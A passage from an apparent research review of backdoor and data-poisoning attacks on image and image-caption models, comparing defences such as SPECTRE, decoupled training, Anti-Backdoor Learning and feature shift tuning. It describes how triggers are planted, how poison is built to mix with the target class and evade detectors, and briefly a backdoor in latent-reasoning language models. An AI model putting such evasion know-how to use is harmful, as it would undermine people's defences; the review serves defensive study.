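| Patch on altered deer | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening often helps, and it was enough on the altered deer. But the quantum-entropy formula is undefined after ordinary whitening, because every variance equals 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so the results in the middle column may partly reflect how the code handled rounding errors.

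*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022), a study of models that many parties train jointly without sharing their data, gives a more general argument. It constructs a case where clean data vary widely in every direction except one, and all the poisoned samples have the same value along that direction. Without whitening, the direction of greatest variance is almost at right angles to the poison, so the filter deletes clean samples and the poisoned share can only rise. Ordinary whitening gives all directions equal variance, so the filter's choice of direction is effectively random. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction almost certainly has little overlap with the one that separates the poison from the clean data.

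The construction proves only that these filters can fail when they score samples along the top direction alone. In the two-dimensional example, distance from the centre would have caught the poison after ordinary whitening. So the ablation table is better evidence of how much the robust step adds with the score SPECTRE uses.

Wang and colleagues also prove that robust whitening succeeds in such cases. The filter shrinks the poisoned share from $\varepsilon$ to order $\varepsilon^m$ if both groups are Gaussian and the shift, measured in clean standard deviations along its own direction, exceeds a constant times roughly $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. A larger $m$ needs a larger constant. Tran and colleagues' lemma needed a shift of order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, measured against the largest variance in any direction. As the poisoned share falls from 5% to 0.1%, $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ grows from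 4.5 to 32, while $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ grows only from 1.7 to 2.6.

However, the theorem holds only if, after whitening, the poisoned group varies less than the clean group in every direction. The one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned samples violates this condition, although SPECTRE still removed all 500. The proof also covers only the version of the score that uses the top direction.

### What the defender has to guess

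The robust estimator and the deletion quota both depend on the poisoned share, and the experiments used its true value. Hayase and colleagues found that results changed little once the quota exceeded the number of poisoned samples. That test varied the number of deletions, but a wrong share in the estimator might do more harm.

To find the target class, SPECTRE computes the best average score for each label and picks the label with the highest, which was correct in every attack with a success rate above 33%. It therefore doesn't have to delete examples from the other nine classes, as Tran and colleagues did. But the procedure always picks one label, so by itself it can't detect that a dataset is clean or that an attacker has used several targets. In the joint-training setting, Wang and colleagues kept two candidate labels. With 30% of participants malicious, the true target was always one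 of the two if the defender could rule out at least one of the ten labels beforehand, but not always if the defender could rule out none.

The few poisoned samples that SPECTRE misses can matter when training continues over many rounds. Wang and colleagues applied SPECTRE in every round of joint training on CIFAR-10 with 15% of participants malicious, and the attack success rate still reached 75.8%. With eight other defences, it reached 87.5% to 93.5%. A little poison got through in each round, and the model eventually learned the trigger. Filtering the data for a second model and stopping its training early brought the rate down to 1.4%.

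Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, tested SPECTRE on very small datasets. Distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic pictures, typically ten per class here, and their attacker tunes the trigger during the compression. SPECTRE sorted poisoned from clean pictures with 20% to 100% accuracy across 16 combinations of dataset, network and distillation method. Half the pictures were poisoned, so guessing would score 50%, and 8 of the 16 results were no better than that. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defence is unreliable against their attack. The test is weak evidence about ordinary datasets, though, because robust estimation depends on a clean majority and estimating a covariance matrix takes many more samples than this.

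Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes in ordinary CIFAR-10, and SPECTRE failed on some of them. With one pixel, it removed at least 118 of 125 poisoned samples in every pair, and at least 493 when there were 500. With three pixels and 125 samples, it removed none of the deer labelled "car" and only one of the dogs labelled "cat", though both attacks had succeeded more than half the time. With 500 planes labelled "truck", it missed 126, and the retrained network still labelled 57.6% of triggered pictures "truck".

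Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the poisoned and clean samples of these pairs at an earlier layer. If so, there was no gap left to find in the last hidden layer. But splitting 125 samples among three pixels leaves about 42 in each group, and a method that has to estimate a covariance and choose $k$ could easily overlook groups that small. A boundary fitted with full knowledge of the poison would help show whether a gap existed, but they report none for these pairs. Qi and colleagues later deliberately defeated SPECTRE with poisoned data designed to mix with the target class.

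## Training with and without labels: where poisoned samples end up

The defences so far look for a gap between clean and poisoned samples in a network that is already trained. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, changed the training itself. They trained a network on the same poisoned dataset with and without labels. The poisoned samples formed their own cluster when the network was trained with labels, but lay among pictures of their true classes when it was trained without labels.

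### The same pictures, without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on pictures without labels, so it needs another source of feedback. Huang and colleagues used SimCLR, a method that makes two distorted copies, or views, of every picture by random cropping, flipping, blurring and colour changes. The network learns to give the two views of one picture similar representations and the views of different pictures dissimilar ones. Researchers call this contrastive learning. For a view $i$ whose partner is $j$, the loss is

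$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}},$$

where $z$ is the representation of a view, sim is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant and the sum runs over all other views in the batch, the group of pictures that the network processes together. No label appears in the formula.

Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on CIFAR-10. BadNets added the trigger to pictures of all kinds and labelled them "cat". The label-consistent attack added the trigger only to pictures of real cats, after altering them slightly to make them hard for a network to recognise. In t-SNE plots of the last hidden layer, the poisoned samples from each attack formed a separate cluster after ordinary training and spread out after training without labels.

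The evidence for this contrast is purely visual, since the plots come without a separation score. The plots also aren't quite comparable, because those for ordinary training include all the poisoned samples and those for SimCLR only 30% of them, which would make any clump in the SimCLR plots harder to see. In a caption, the paper describes the altered cats under SimCLR as close to other cats, but in an appendix it describes them as scattered over different areas, and explains that the alterations make them resemble other classes to a network.

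### What a wrong label does

Huang and colleagues attribute the cluster to training with labels, for much the same reason that Tran and colleagues gave for the mean shift. About 250 of the 5,000 plane images in the BadNets experiment carry the trigger and the label "cat", and the network can fit those labels while still recognising the other 4,750 only by responding strongly to the trigger.

Training without labels does not reward the network for grouping triggered planes with triggered ships. The contrastive loss even discourages it, because if the trigger dominated the representation, different poisoned images in a batch would be hard to tell apart.

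But the two training runs differed in more than the labels. SimCLR used much stronger distortions than ordinary training and ran for 1,000 passes over the data instead of 200. Huang and colleagues say that strong distortions damage the trigger and make it unlearnable. A network trained with labels and the same distortions would show how much of the effect comes from the labels and how much from the distortions, but they don't report one.

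### A defence in three stages

Huang and colleagues turned the observation into a training procedure.

1. Remove all labels and train the feature extractor with SimCLR.
2. Freeze the feature extractor, put the labels back and train only the final layers on all the data.
3. Keep the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss and remove the rest. Then train the whole network on both halves with a semi-supervised method, which learns from labelled and unlabelled pictures together.

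Stage 2 works because a simple final layer gives nearly the same scores to nearby points. If the triggered planes lie among ordinary planes, the layer can't classify them as cats without also classifying many ordinary planes as cats. Since the correct labels outnumber the false ones, training favors classifying them all as planes. The poisoned samples then have a high loss, which stage 3 uses to find them. To widen the gap in loss between poisoned and clean samples, Huang and colleagues added a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss that swaps the roles of prediction and label.

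The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned, or 2.5% for the label-consistent attack. The last column shows a variant in which they trained the feature extractor with labels and left the other stages unchanged.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attack success rate, ordinary training | Accuracy, three stages | Attack success rate, three stages | Attack success rate, labels kept in stage 1 |
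|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.9% | 100% | 92.4% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Picture blended over the image | 94.1% | 98.3% | 92.2% | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| Warping of the image | 94.3% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 0.4% | 98.4% |
| Label-consistent | 94.8% | 99.2% | 91.5% | 0.3% | 98.5% |

On 30 classes of ImageNet, the three stages reduced attack success rates from between 90% and 96% to at most 0.33%, and accuracy changed by about one point or less. Replacing SimCLR with either of two other self-supervised methods made little difference.

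The last column is stronger evidence than the plots, because it shows that the later stages have no effect when the feature extractor has learned from the poisoned labels. The first two stages block most of the attack by themselves. With ordinary cross-entropy in stage 2 and no stage 3, the attack success rate was between 5% and 12%, even though the final layers had trained on every false label. Accuracy was only 80% to 82%, so some of those successes are probably ordinary classification errors.

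Huang and colleagues took the 1,500 pictures labelled "cat" with the highest loss after stage 2. In the warping attack, 99.5% of them were poisoned, compared with 1.0% of the 1,500 that spectral signatures picked using an ordinarily trained network. A random choice would have given about 34%. In the label-consistent attack, 34.5% of the high-loss pictures were poisoned, not far above the 25% that a random choice would give. So high loss on the unlabelled representation is a much better sign of a wrong label than of a trigger. Stage 3 still excluded all but 13 of the 1,250 altered cats, presumably because cats are hard to classify and the filter discards half of the whole dataset.

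### Binding a trigger to a class without labels

In BadNets, the poisoned pictures come from every class, so without labels nothing links the trigger to any one class. An attacker who expects training without labels can put the trigger on pictures of one class only. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues did this in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) with ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. They added a patch at random positions to half the pictures of one class, such as Rottweilers, or 0.5% of the data. After self-supervised training, they fitted a linear classifier on a small set of clean, labelled pictures.

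They then counted how many of 4,950 triggered test pictures from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class. The averages over ten target classes were 461, 830 and 1,442 for MoCo v2, MSF and BYOL, three methods that train a network to represent two views of a picture similarly. Networks trained on clean data made 13 to 23 such errors. The attack had almost no effect on two older methods, which learn by solving jigsaw puzzles and by guessing how far a picture has been rotated. Those methods don't compare views, though they are also much less accurate.

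Saha and colleagues tested whether the network learns to link the patch with dogs by matching a view that includes the patch to one that doesn't. When they made sure that the patch appeared in only one view of each poisoned picture, the number of errors fell from 461 to 52. Pulling a dog with a patch towards the same dog without one probably teaches the network to ignore the patch, as it learns to ignore changes of colour.

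They propose instead that the patch matters when it appears in both views. It looks nearly the same in each, so the network can easily match the views by detecting it. Since the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the network learns it as part of their usual surroundings. This account fits another of their experiments, in which they put the trigger on a random 5% of all pictures. Accuracy on triggered test pictures was then only about five points lower than for a clean network.

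Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, reached a similar conclusion about the two views. On CIFAR-10 under SimCLR, the attack succeeded 33.2% of the time with a randomly placed patch. With the patch fixed in a corner, where random cropping often removes it, the rate was 10.5%, about chance. They then used a faint pattern that covers the whole image and so survives cropping. With 1% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 85.3% of the time under SimCLR and 61.9% and 74.9% under two other methods.

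Li, Pang and colleagues explain the binding with a short derivation. Suppose that the representation of a triggered picture is a mixture of the picture's own representation and the trigger's, $f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger. Let $x^+$ and $r^+$ be the picture and the trigger as they appear in the other view. The similarity of the two views is then

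$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big].$$

The last term grows as the trigger's representation approaches the class's, so training that increases the total pulls the two together, most strongly when $\alpha$ is one half.

This derivation is only a heuristic, because its formula omits the step in cosine similarity that scales each vector to length 1. If the trigger and the class are at right angles and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the formula gives two identical views a similarity of 0.5, compared with 1 if trigger and class coincide. With the scaling, identical views score 1 in both cases, so nothing pulls the trigger towards the class. The derivation needs another factor, such as differences between the views, to produce that pull.

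They also prove that the average similarity between triggered pictures from other classes and clean target pictures is at least $\alpha - \epsilon/(2(1-\alpha))$ for a small $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon$ = 0.1, this bound is 0.04 at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.4 at 0.5 and −0.05 at 0.95. They conclude that the mixing first rises and then falls as the trigger gets stronger. Their measurements support this, though a falling lower bound doesn't prove it. They found the 100 nearest clean neighbours of each triggered picture, using pictures from all classes. As the trigger grew stronger, the share of neighbours from the target class rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate also rose and then fell, with a lag. In an ordinary backdoor trained with labels, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there.

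The trigger seems to attach to a region of the representation space rather than to exactly one class. In a version of Saha and colleagues' attack on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the five most common wrong labels for triggered pictures were all dog breeds. Li, Pang and colleagues bound a trigger to trucks and then fitted a classifier for a dataset without that class. The classifier tended to label triggered pictures as buses, pickup trucks and trains.

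### Mixed with the class, but tightly packed

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, compared training with and without labels, using the same triggers and poisoning 1% of the data in each case. To measure how much poisoned and clean samples mixed, they treated the poisoned samples as an extra class and looked at the nearest neighbours of clean pictures from the target class. With labels, poisoned samples were about as rare among these neighbours as pictures of any unrelated class. Without labels, they were much more common. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, roughly the same share as came from the target class.

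They also ran SCAn on CIFAR-10, with its threshold set to flag 0.5% or 2% of clean pictures.

| Trigger | Clean pictures flagged | Poisoned found, trained with labels | Poisoned found, trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern over the whole image | 0.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |
| Pattern over the whole image | 2% | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| Patch | 0.5% | 51.5% | 28.4% |
| Patch | 2% | 85.5% | 76.7% |

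The difference is large for the pattern but much smaller for the patch at the looser threshold. The figures also depend on details of the attack, since the 2022 paper reports 97.0% for a patch under training with labels.

Removing neurons showed a clearer difference between the two networks. Li, Pang and colleagues deleted the neurons in the last hidden layer that clean pictures activate least. In the network trained with labels, deleting about 240 of them eliminated the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive network, they had to delete nearly all the neurons, and accuracy fell along with the attack success rate. Evidently, the trigger relied on neurons that clean pictures barely used in the network trained with labels, but shared neurons with clean pictures in the contrastive one.

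They also estimated how much information the representation of a triggered picture contains about the representation of the same picture without the trigger. In training with labels, this information dropped quickly to its minimum as the trigger grew stronger. In contrastive training it declined gradually, and the attack worked best while some of it remained. This is further evidence against a strong trace of the original class in ordinary backdoors, although estimates from 2,000 pictures in a space of hundreds of dimensions are rough.

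The contrastive poison was still detectable despite the mixing, because triggered pictures were packed much more tightly than those of any clean class. A one-dimensional example shows how a group can be both mixed and distinct. Eight clean points lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and three poisoned ones at 4.9, 5 and 5.1. Both groups have a mean of 5, so there is no mean shift and a spectral score ranks the poisoned points last. The poisoned points are also among the nearest neighbours of the clean points at 4 and 6. But adjacent poisoned points are 0.1 apart and clean ones at least 1 apart, so a method that looks for dense regions finds the poison easily.

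Li, Pang and colleagues used density in this way on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. One clustering method found 96.6% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 10.2% of the clean ones. After retraining on the remaining data, the attack success rate was 13.3%. With a stricter setting, the method found 80.1% of the poisoned samples and flagged only 0.4% of the clean ones, but the success rate after retraining was 43.8%. A slower method found 99.6% of the poisoned samples and flagged no clean ones. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, likewise used a network trained on the poisoned data to find the poisoned samples. After they removed what they found and retrained, accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 38.2% to 63.7%, compared with 64.6% for a clean network.

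These attacks are a problem for the three-stage defence because they target the kind of training used in its first stage. Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and designed a trigger to make poisoned samples cluster under self-supervised training. That attack succeeded only 1.0% of the time. But Li, Pang and colleagues' attack mixes poisoned samples with the target class instead of clustering them apart. When they tested the third-stage filter, poisoned samples received about the same confidence as clean ones, with less variation, so no threshold could separate the two well. They did not test the complete procedure.

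### When every label is right

Poisoned samples can form a cluster even when their labels are correct. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class. When Huang and colleagues did this with cat pictures, the altered pictures formed a cluster after ordinary training. The altered deer pictures in Hayase and colleagues' experiments also formed a cluster, and SPECTRE removed all 125 of them.

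Neither case settles the question, because the attacker had altered the pictures to make them hard to recognise. A cat that looks like a frog to the network is in effect mislabelled, even if a person would call it a cat, so the network again has to rely on the trigger to fit the label.

The 2023 comparison is a better test because two of its attacks on networks trained with labels only added the trigger to randomly chosen pictures of the target class, leaving the labels correct and the content easy to recognise. In the t-SNE plot for one of these attacks, the poisoned samples still formed a group well apart from the clean members of their class, and the neighbour measure also showed little mixing. The gap appeared even though the backdoors had success rates of only 31.5% and 66.7% on CIFAR-10.

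So poisoned samples can form a cluster even when their labels are correct, but labels still matter, because similar poison mixed with its class when the network trained without labels. A likely reason is that training with labels strengthens any feature that predicts the label. The trigger predicts it perfectly and is simpler than the shape of a cat, and the network's loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. Once the network can predict the label from the trigger, representing the rest of the picture as it does for other cats does little to reduce the loss further. A wrong label adds to this effect, because the rest of the picture then predicts a different class.

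Li, Pang and colleagues' result may not carry over to fully trained networks, because they matched the two kinds of training by accuracy. Their networks trained with labels reached only about 82% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95% for Huang and colleagues' undefended networks.

### Captions in place of labels

Many large models learn from pictures paired with captions. CLIP, the best-known method, trains the model to place a picture's representation close to that of its own caption and far from those of other pictures' captions. Captions serve much the same purpose as labels, and an attacker can falsify them in the same way, by pairing triggered pictures with captions that name the target.

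Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied where such pictures end up. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs is enough for an almost perfect attack success rate. They found that poisoned pictures have far sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones, and they measured this with a ratio of distances. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from picture $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours. The score is

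$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

A picture scores 6/2 = 3 if its $k$-th nearest neighbour is 6 units away and each of its neighbours is 2 units from its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. An ordinary picture scores about 1. General-purpose outlier detectors of this kind found the poisoned pictures with high accuracy, while detectors designed for classifiers trained with labels failed in some cases.

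The poison in CLIP therefore stands apart, as mislabelled poison does in an ordinary classifier, but it is sparse, whereas Li, Pang and colleagues found their contrastive poison to be dense. Both results may hold, because measured density depends on how many neighbours one counts. In a tight group of ten pictures far from everything else, each picture's fifth-nearest neighbour is close and its fiftieth is far away. The attacks also differ, since the one on CLIP changes the captions and the other uses only pictures from the target class, without text.

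Huang, Erfani and colleagues also ran their detectors on the original CC3M, a public dataset of captioned pictures, without poisoning it. They found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted on purpose, and a popular openly available CLIP model had already learned it.

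## When the poisoned cluster appears during training, and what becomes of it

Tran, Chen, Tang, Hayase and their colleagues examined finished networks, so their results don't show when the gap between triggered and clean pictures opens, or whether it would last if training went on. Most of the evidence on timing comes from the training loss. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, trained a small network on each version and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean pictures during training.

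For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned pictures fell much faster than on clean ones during the first few passes over the data. For six of them it was almost zero after two passes. The other three were an attack that adds a wave pattern to correctly labelled pictures and two attacks that tune the poison to the network's internal features. With BadNets, the loss fell faster at 10% poisoning than at 5% or 1%.

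Li, Koren and colleagues attribute this to the trigger, which is easy to recognise and is always paired with the same label, whereas a clean dataset always contains some hard pictures. They consider this simplicity a weakness of every effective attack, since a trigger that is hard to learn would need far more poisoned samples.

But a network can also learn a trigger late. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) penalized a network for reacting strongly to small changes in a picture. With 2% of the data poisoned and the strongest penalty, the attack success rate was 6.6% in a run of 90 passes and 70.7% in a run of 450.

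### Picking out poison by its low loss

Deleting the pictures that the network learns first is a poor defence. After 20 passes of ordinary training under a BadNets attack, Li, Koren and colleagues took the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10 only 26% of these were poisoned, when a random choice would give 10%. The share was 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on GTSRB. By that stage the network had also learned many clean pictures, and some poisoned ones still had a high loss.

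Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, therefore keeps the clean loss from falling.

1. For the first 20 passes, reverse the direction of training for any picture whose loss drops below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for its label. Clean pictures stay near that level, while poisoned ones sink below it anyway because the network learns them so quickly.
2. Set aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss.
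3. Train normally for 60 passes to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 passes, raise the loss on the pictures set aside, which breaks the link between trigger and label.

With step 1 in place, every picture set aside in the BadNets test was poisoned, on all three datasets. The average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. The defence did worst against an attack that mixes features of ordinary pictures (29.8%), one that uses a different trigger for each picture (18.5%) and one that blends a pattern over the whole image (16.2%).

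How quickly the network learned each attack doesn't explain these failures. It had fitted the last two of those attacks within two passes through the data, while the three attacks whose loss fell most slowly ended with success rates below 0.1%. With 70% of the data poisoned, the defence also left success rates of 62% for the blended pattern and 69% for the picture-specific triggers, but only 5% for BadNets.

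The defence's success also depends on the network. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) reran the defence with several loss thresholds and reported the best result for each attack. On CIFAR-10, with the small network that Li, Koren and colleagues had used, no attack succeeded more than 10.3% of the time. With the larger ResNet-18, an attack that warps the image succeeded 55.8% of the time. On GTSRB with ResNet-18, the warping and blended attacks succeeded 99.9% and 97.7% of the time, so the defence had essentially no effect on them.

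### What a loss curve says about representations

The final layer computes its scores directly from the representation, so two pictures with the same label but different losses must have representations that differ in directions the output uses. After two training passes, the poisoned pictures had almost no loss and the clean ones still had a good deal, so the two groups can't have coincided then, though they may have overlapped. The published clean curve also averages over all ten classes, while the relevant comparison is with clean pictures from the target class.

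Once both losses are close to zero, the argument no longer works, because two pictures can have the same loss and still lie far apart, as in the three-dimensional example from the introduction. Loss curves can therefore show that some gap exists early in training, but not whether it persists.

Direct measurements over time are much rarer. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports one for language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. During the attack, the variance within each class of representations fell steadily from one pass to the next while the attack success rate went up and down, so the output was a poor guide to what was happening inside the network. But the variance within a class differs from the distance between its clean and triggered members, and I know of no reason to expect the two to change together.

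### A network trained to prefer the backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger train a network to recognise the backdoor as well as possible and use it to pick out the poisoned pictures, whereas other defences of this kind try to collect clean ones.

Their four-stage procedure scores each picture with $C(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the picture's label and $C$ is a constant. Huang, Li and colleagues added the same term to their loss. A picture counts as suspect if its score is below $C/2$, that is, if $p$ is above one half.

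1. Train a network on all the data for 20 passes and keep the half with the lowest scores.
2. Train a new network, the reference model, on that half, then raise its loss on the other half for one pass. Score all the data, keep the lower-scoring half of the suspects and repeat, for 20 rounds in total.
3. Use the reference model from the first round to recover clean pictures that the last one wrongly suspects.
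4. Train the final network on everything judged clean.

Stage 3 is necessary because the last reference model flags most of the clean pictures in the target class as suspicious, since a network trained mainly on pictures labelled "plane" will tend to label other pictures "plane" too. The first reference model has still learned something about ordinary pictures. In a t-SNE plot of its representations for the blended attack, poisoned and clean pictures form two clusters. Zhao and Wressnegger say this separates the two kinds within the target class in particular. However, the split uses the scores and involves no clustering.

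Using the reference model from the ninth round in stage 3 made the final network less accurate, because clean pictures of the target class also had low scores. The stronger the bias towards the backdoor, the less the model's output distinguished these pictures from poisoned ones.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method found between 98.5% and 100% of the poisoned pictures in six attacks. Between a quarter and just under half of the pictures it removed were clean. The final networks gave the target label to at most 1.2% of triggered pictures.

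The two clusters are weak evidence about ordinary training, because stage 2 starts with data already rich in poison and then pushes the network away from mostly clean pictures, which would tend to drive the groups apart. The plot of the final network is more informative. That network's training data contained almost no poison, and the original poisoned pictures lay among their true classes, much as they did when Huang, Li and colleagues trained without labels.

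### Should the two groups merge in the end?

Papyan, Han and Donoho gave a reason to expect the cluster to disappear. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), they continued training networks that already classified every training picture correctly. Across seven datasets and three kinds of network, the representations of each class shrank towards their average. The class averages moved towards equal lengths and equal angles from one another, and the final layer came to pick the class with the nearest average.

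If the last-layer features of every picture labelled "bird" shrink to one point, the doctored plane pictures and the real bird pictures end up in the same place. The covariance formula for a poisoned class gives the same result. Its terms can't cancel, so if the total variance goes to zero, the gap between the poisoned and clean means must too.

Real training stops before that limit, and a small poisoned group can stay far away in a class that looks nearly collapsed. Let $v$ be the variance left in the class, summed over all directions, $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share and $\Delta$ the mean shift. The formula then gives

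$$\|\Delta\|^2 \le \frac{v}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

If $v$ is 1, pictures typically lie about one unit from the class average. A poisoned group that makes up 5% of the class can then be up to 4.6 units from the clean pictures, and one that makes up 1% can be up to 10 units away.

A class can also shrink without the gap between its groups closing relative to their size. If we divide the positions of the five points from the introduction (birds at 0, 1 and 2, planes at 8 and 9) by 100, the class is almost a single point, but its silhouette score is still 0.84 and k-means still separates the birds from the planes perfectly. The groups merge only if the gap shrinks faster than they do.

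Such groups can last a long time. The original classes inside Yang, Steinhardt and Hu's merged classes were still distinct after 1,000 epochs, and Huang, Li and colleagues' poisoned cluster was still there after 200. Neither result shows that the groups would survive indefinitely.

### How far collapse goes with poison in the data

Granziol assumes that triggered pictures end up very close to the target class, and he tests this on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning. He measured how far the average representation of each class lay from the clean average of the target class, with and without the trigger. For the nine other classes, the distance was between 5.1 and 6.2 without the trigger and between 1.1 and 1.8 with it. The triggered groups were also tighter than the clean ones.

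So the groups moved most of the way but did not merge. Triggered pictures of the target class have no other class's features to retain, yet their average lay 1.9 from that of the same pictures without the trigger, slightly farther than for any other class. At least part of the remaining gap must therefore come from the trigger.

These figures leave it unclear whether a defender could separate the groups. Clean members of the target class typically lie 2.2 from their own average, which is more than the gap of 1.4. But if that spread were divided evenly among 64 directions, the standard deviation in each would be 0.275, and the gap would be about five standard deviations. If the spread lay entirely along the gap, the gap would be less than one standard deviation.

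Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, tracked collapse in clean and backdoored networks over 350 passes through the training data. The networks reached zero training error after about 120 passes. One measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between class averages, and is lower when collapse is more complete. On CIFAR-10 it was about the same for clean and backdoored networks. On GTSRB it ended at 0.16 for a clean network and at 1.35, 2.25 and 5.06 with 5%, 10% and 20% of the data poisoned. They report much weaker collapse in backdoored networks on CIFAR-100 too, but the figures hardly differ: 0.89 for the clean network, 0.92 at 1% poisoning and 0.88 at 5%.

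The GTSRB result shows that poison can disturb collapse, but not that a separate poisoned cluster is the cause. The paper also measures the share of pictures that the final layer and the nearest class average assign to different classes, which rose from zero to 16.8% at 20% poisoning. The paper's definition counts each of the 43 classes equally, so the target class alone could contribute at most 2.3 percentage points. If the code follows that definition, the disturbance had spread to at least eight classes.

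The poisoning rates were also very high. Even 5% of GTSRB is about 1,960 images, twice the size of an average class. On CIFAR-10, the measure averages over ten classes, so a modest gap inside one of them could easily go unnoticed.

### Further training on clean pictures

A defender can fine-tune a backdoored network by training it further on a small set of clean pictures. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, and found that the outcome depended on how much of the original training data was poisoned.

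At poisoning rates of 10% and above, retraining only the final layer cut the attack success rate to below 5% for the three tested attacks that used false labels, and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. Because the feature extractor was frozen, the representations did not move, so the cluster remained and only its link to the label changed. Li, Koren and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect with BadNets, where retraining the last layers on mostly clean data left a success rate of 22.3%, while retraining all layers left 99.1%.

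The same treatment failed at 1% poisoning. The table gives the attack success rates for two attacks and, for the blended attack, the position of the triggered pictures in t-SNE plots.

| What the defender retrains | BadNets | Blended | Triggered pictures, blended attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 98.1% | Mixed with the target class |
| Final layer only | 100% | 99.0% | Unchanged, since the extractor is frozen |
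| Whole network | 99.8% | 82.4% | Still mixed |
| Whole network, after resetting the final layer | 16.7% | 61.2% | Still mixed |
| Feature extractor only, with a random, frozen final layer | 3.2% | 8.5% | Apart from the target class |
| Whole network, with a penalty for resembling the old final layer | 0.01% | 0.2% | Apart from the target class |

Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the groups are. In their plots, the triggered images formed a distinct group at 10% poisoning but were mixed in with the target class at 1%. The second half of this explanation is sound because a simple final layer treats nearby points alike, which is also why Huang, Li and colleagues' second stage works.

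A separate cluster of triggered inputs makes it possible to repair the network by changing only its final layer, but does not guarantee that retraining this layer on clean pictures will remove the backdoor. Retraining hardly changes the layer's weights along directions that clean pictures barely use. If the trigger acts along such a direction, the backdoor can survive however distinct the cluster is.

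The plots also conflict with earlier evidence that a small number of poisoned samples can form a separate group, which Qi and colleagues saw for TaCT with 150 poisoned samples, or 0.3% of the data. Min and colleagues plotted test images, and t-SNE can hide a gap that exists in other dimensions, so "tangled" may overstate how thoroughly the groups had merged.

The last method in the table, which Min and colleagues call feature shift tuning, resets the final layer and minimises

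$$\text{cross-entropy} + \alpha\, w\cdot w^{\text{ori}},$$

where $w$ is the new final layer, $w^{\text{ori}}$ the old one and $\alpha$ a constant, with the length of $w$ held fixed. The second term pushes the new layer away from the old one, so the extractor has to rearrange the clean pictures to keep its accuracy. Triggered pictures take no part in this training, which is probably why they get left behind. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 87.8% to 0.5%, and accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%.

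Gu, Javidi and colleagues based a similar repair on neural collapse. They replaced the final layer with a random one with the symmetric form that neural collapse predicts, froze it, and retrained the rest of the network on clean data amounting to 5% of the training set. For a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 2.9%, compared with 10.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

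In the plots for the blended attack at 1% poisoning, the triggered images were mixed with the target class while the backdoor worked, and were separate from that class after the two most effective repairs. At 10% poisoning, they were separate while the backdoor still worked. A visible gap in the last hidden layer therefore isn't enough to tell whether a backdoor is active, and removing a backdoor may make the separation clearer.

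## Poisoned data built to mix with the target class

Plots by Min and colleagues suggest that poisoned samples can mix with the target class when they are few. Qi and colleagues tried to produce such mixing on purpose, with an attacker who changes only part of the training data. The earlier TaCT attack was a step toward this, but SPECTRE still removed all of its poisoned samples in Qi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

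### Why the gap might arise

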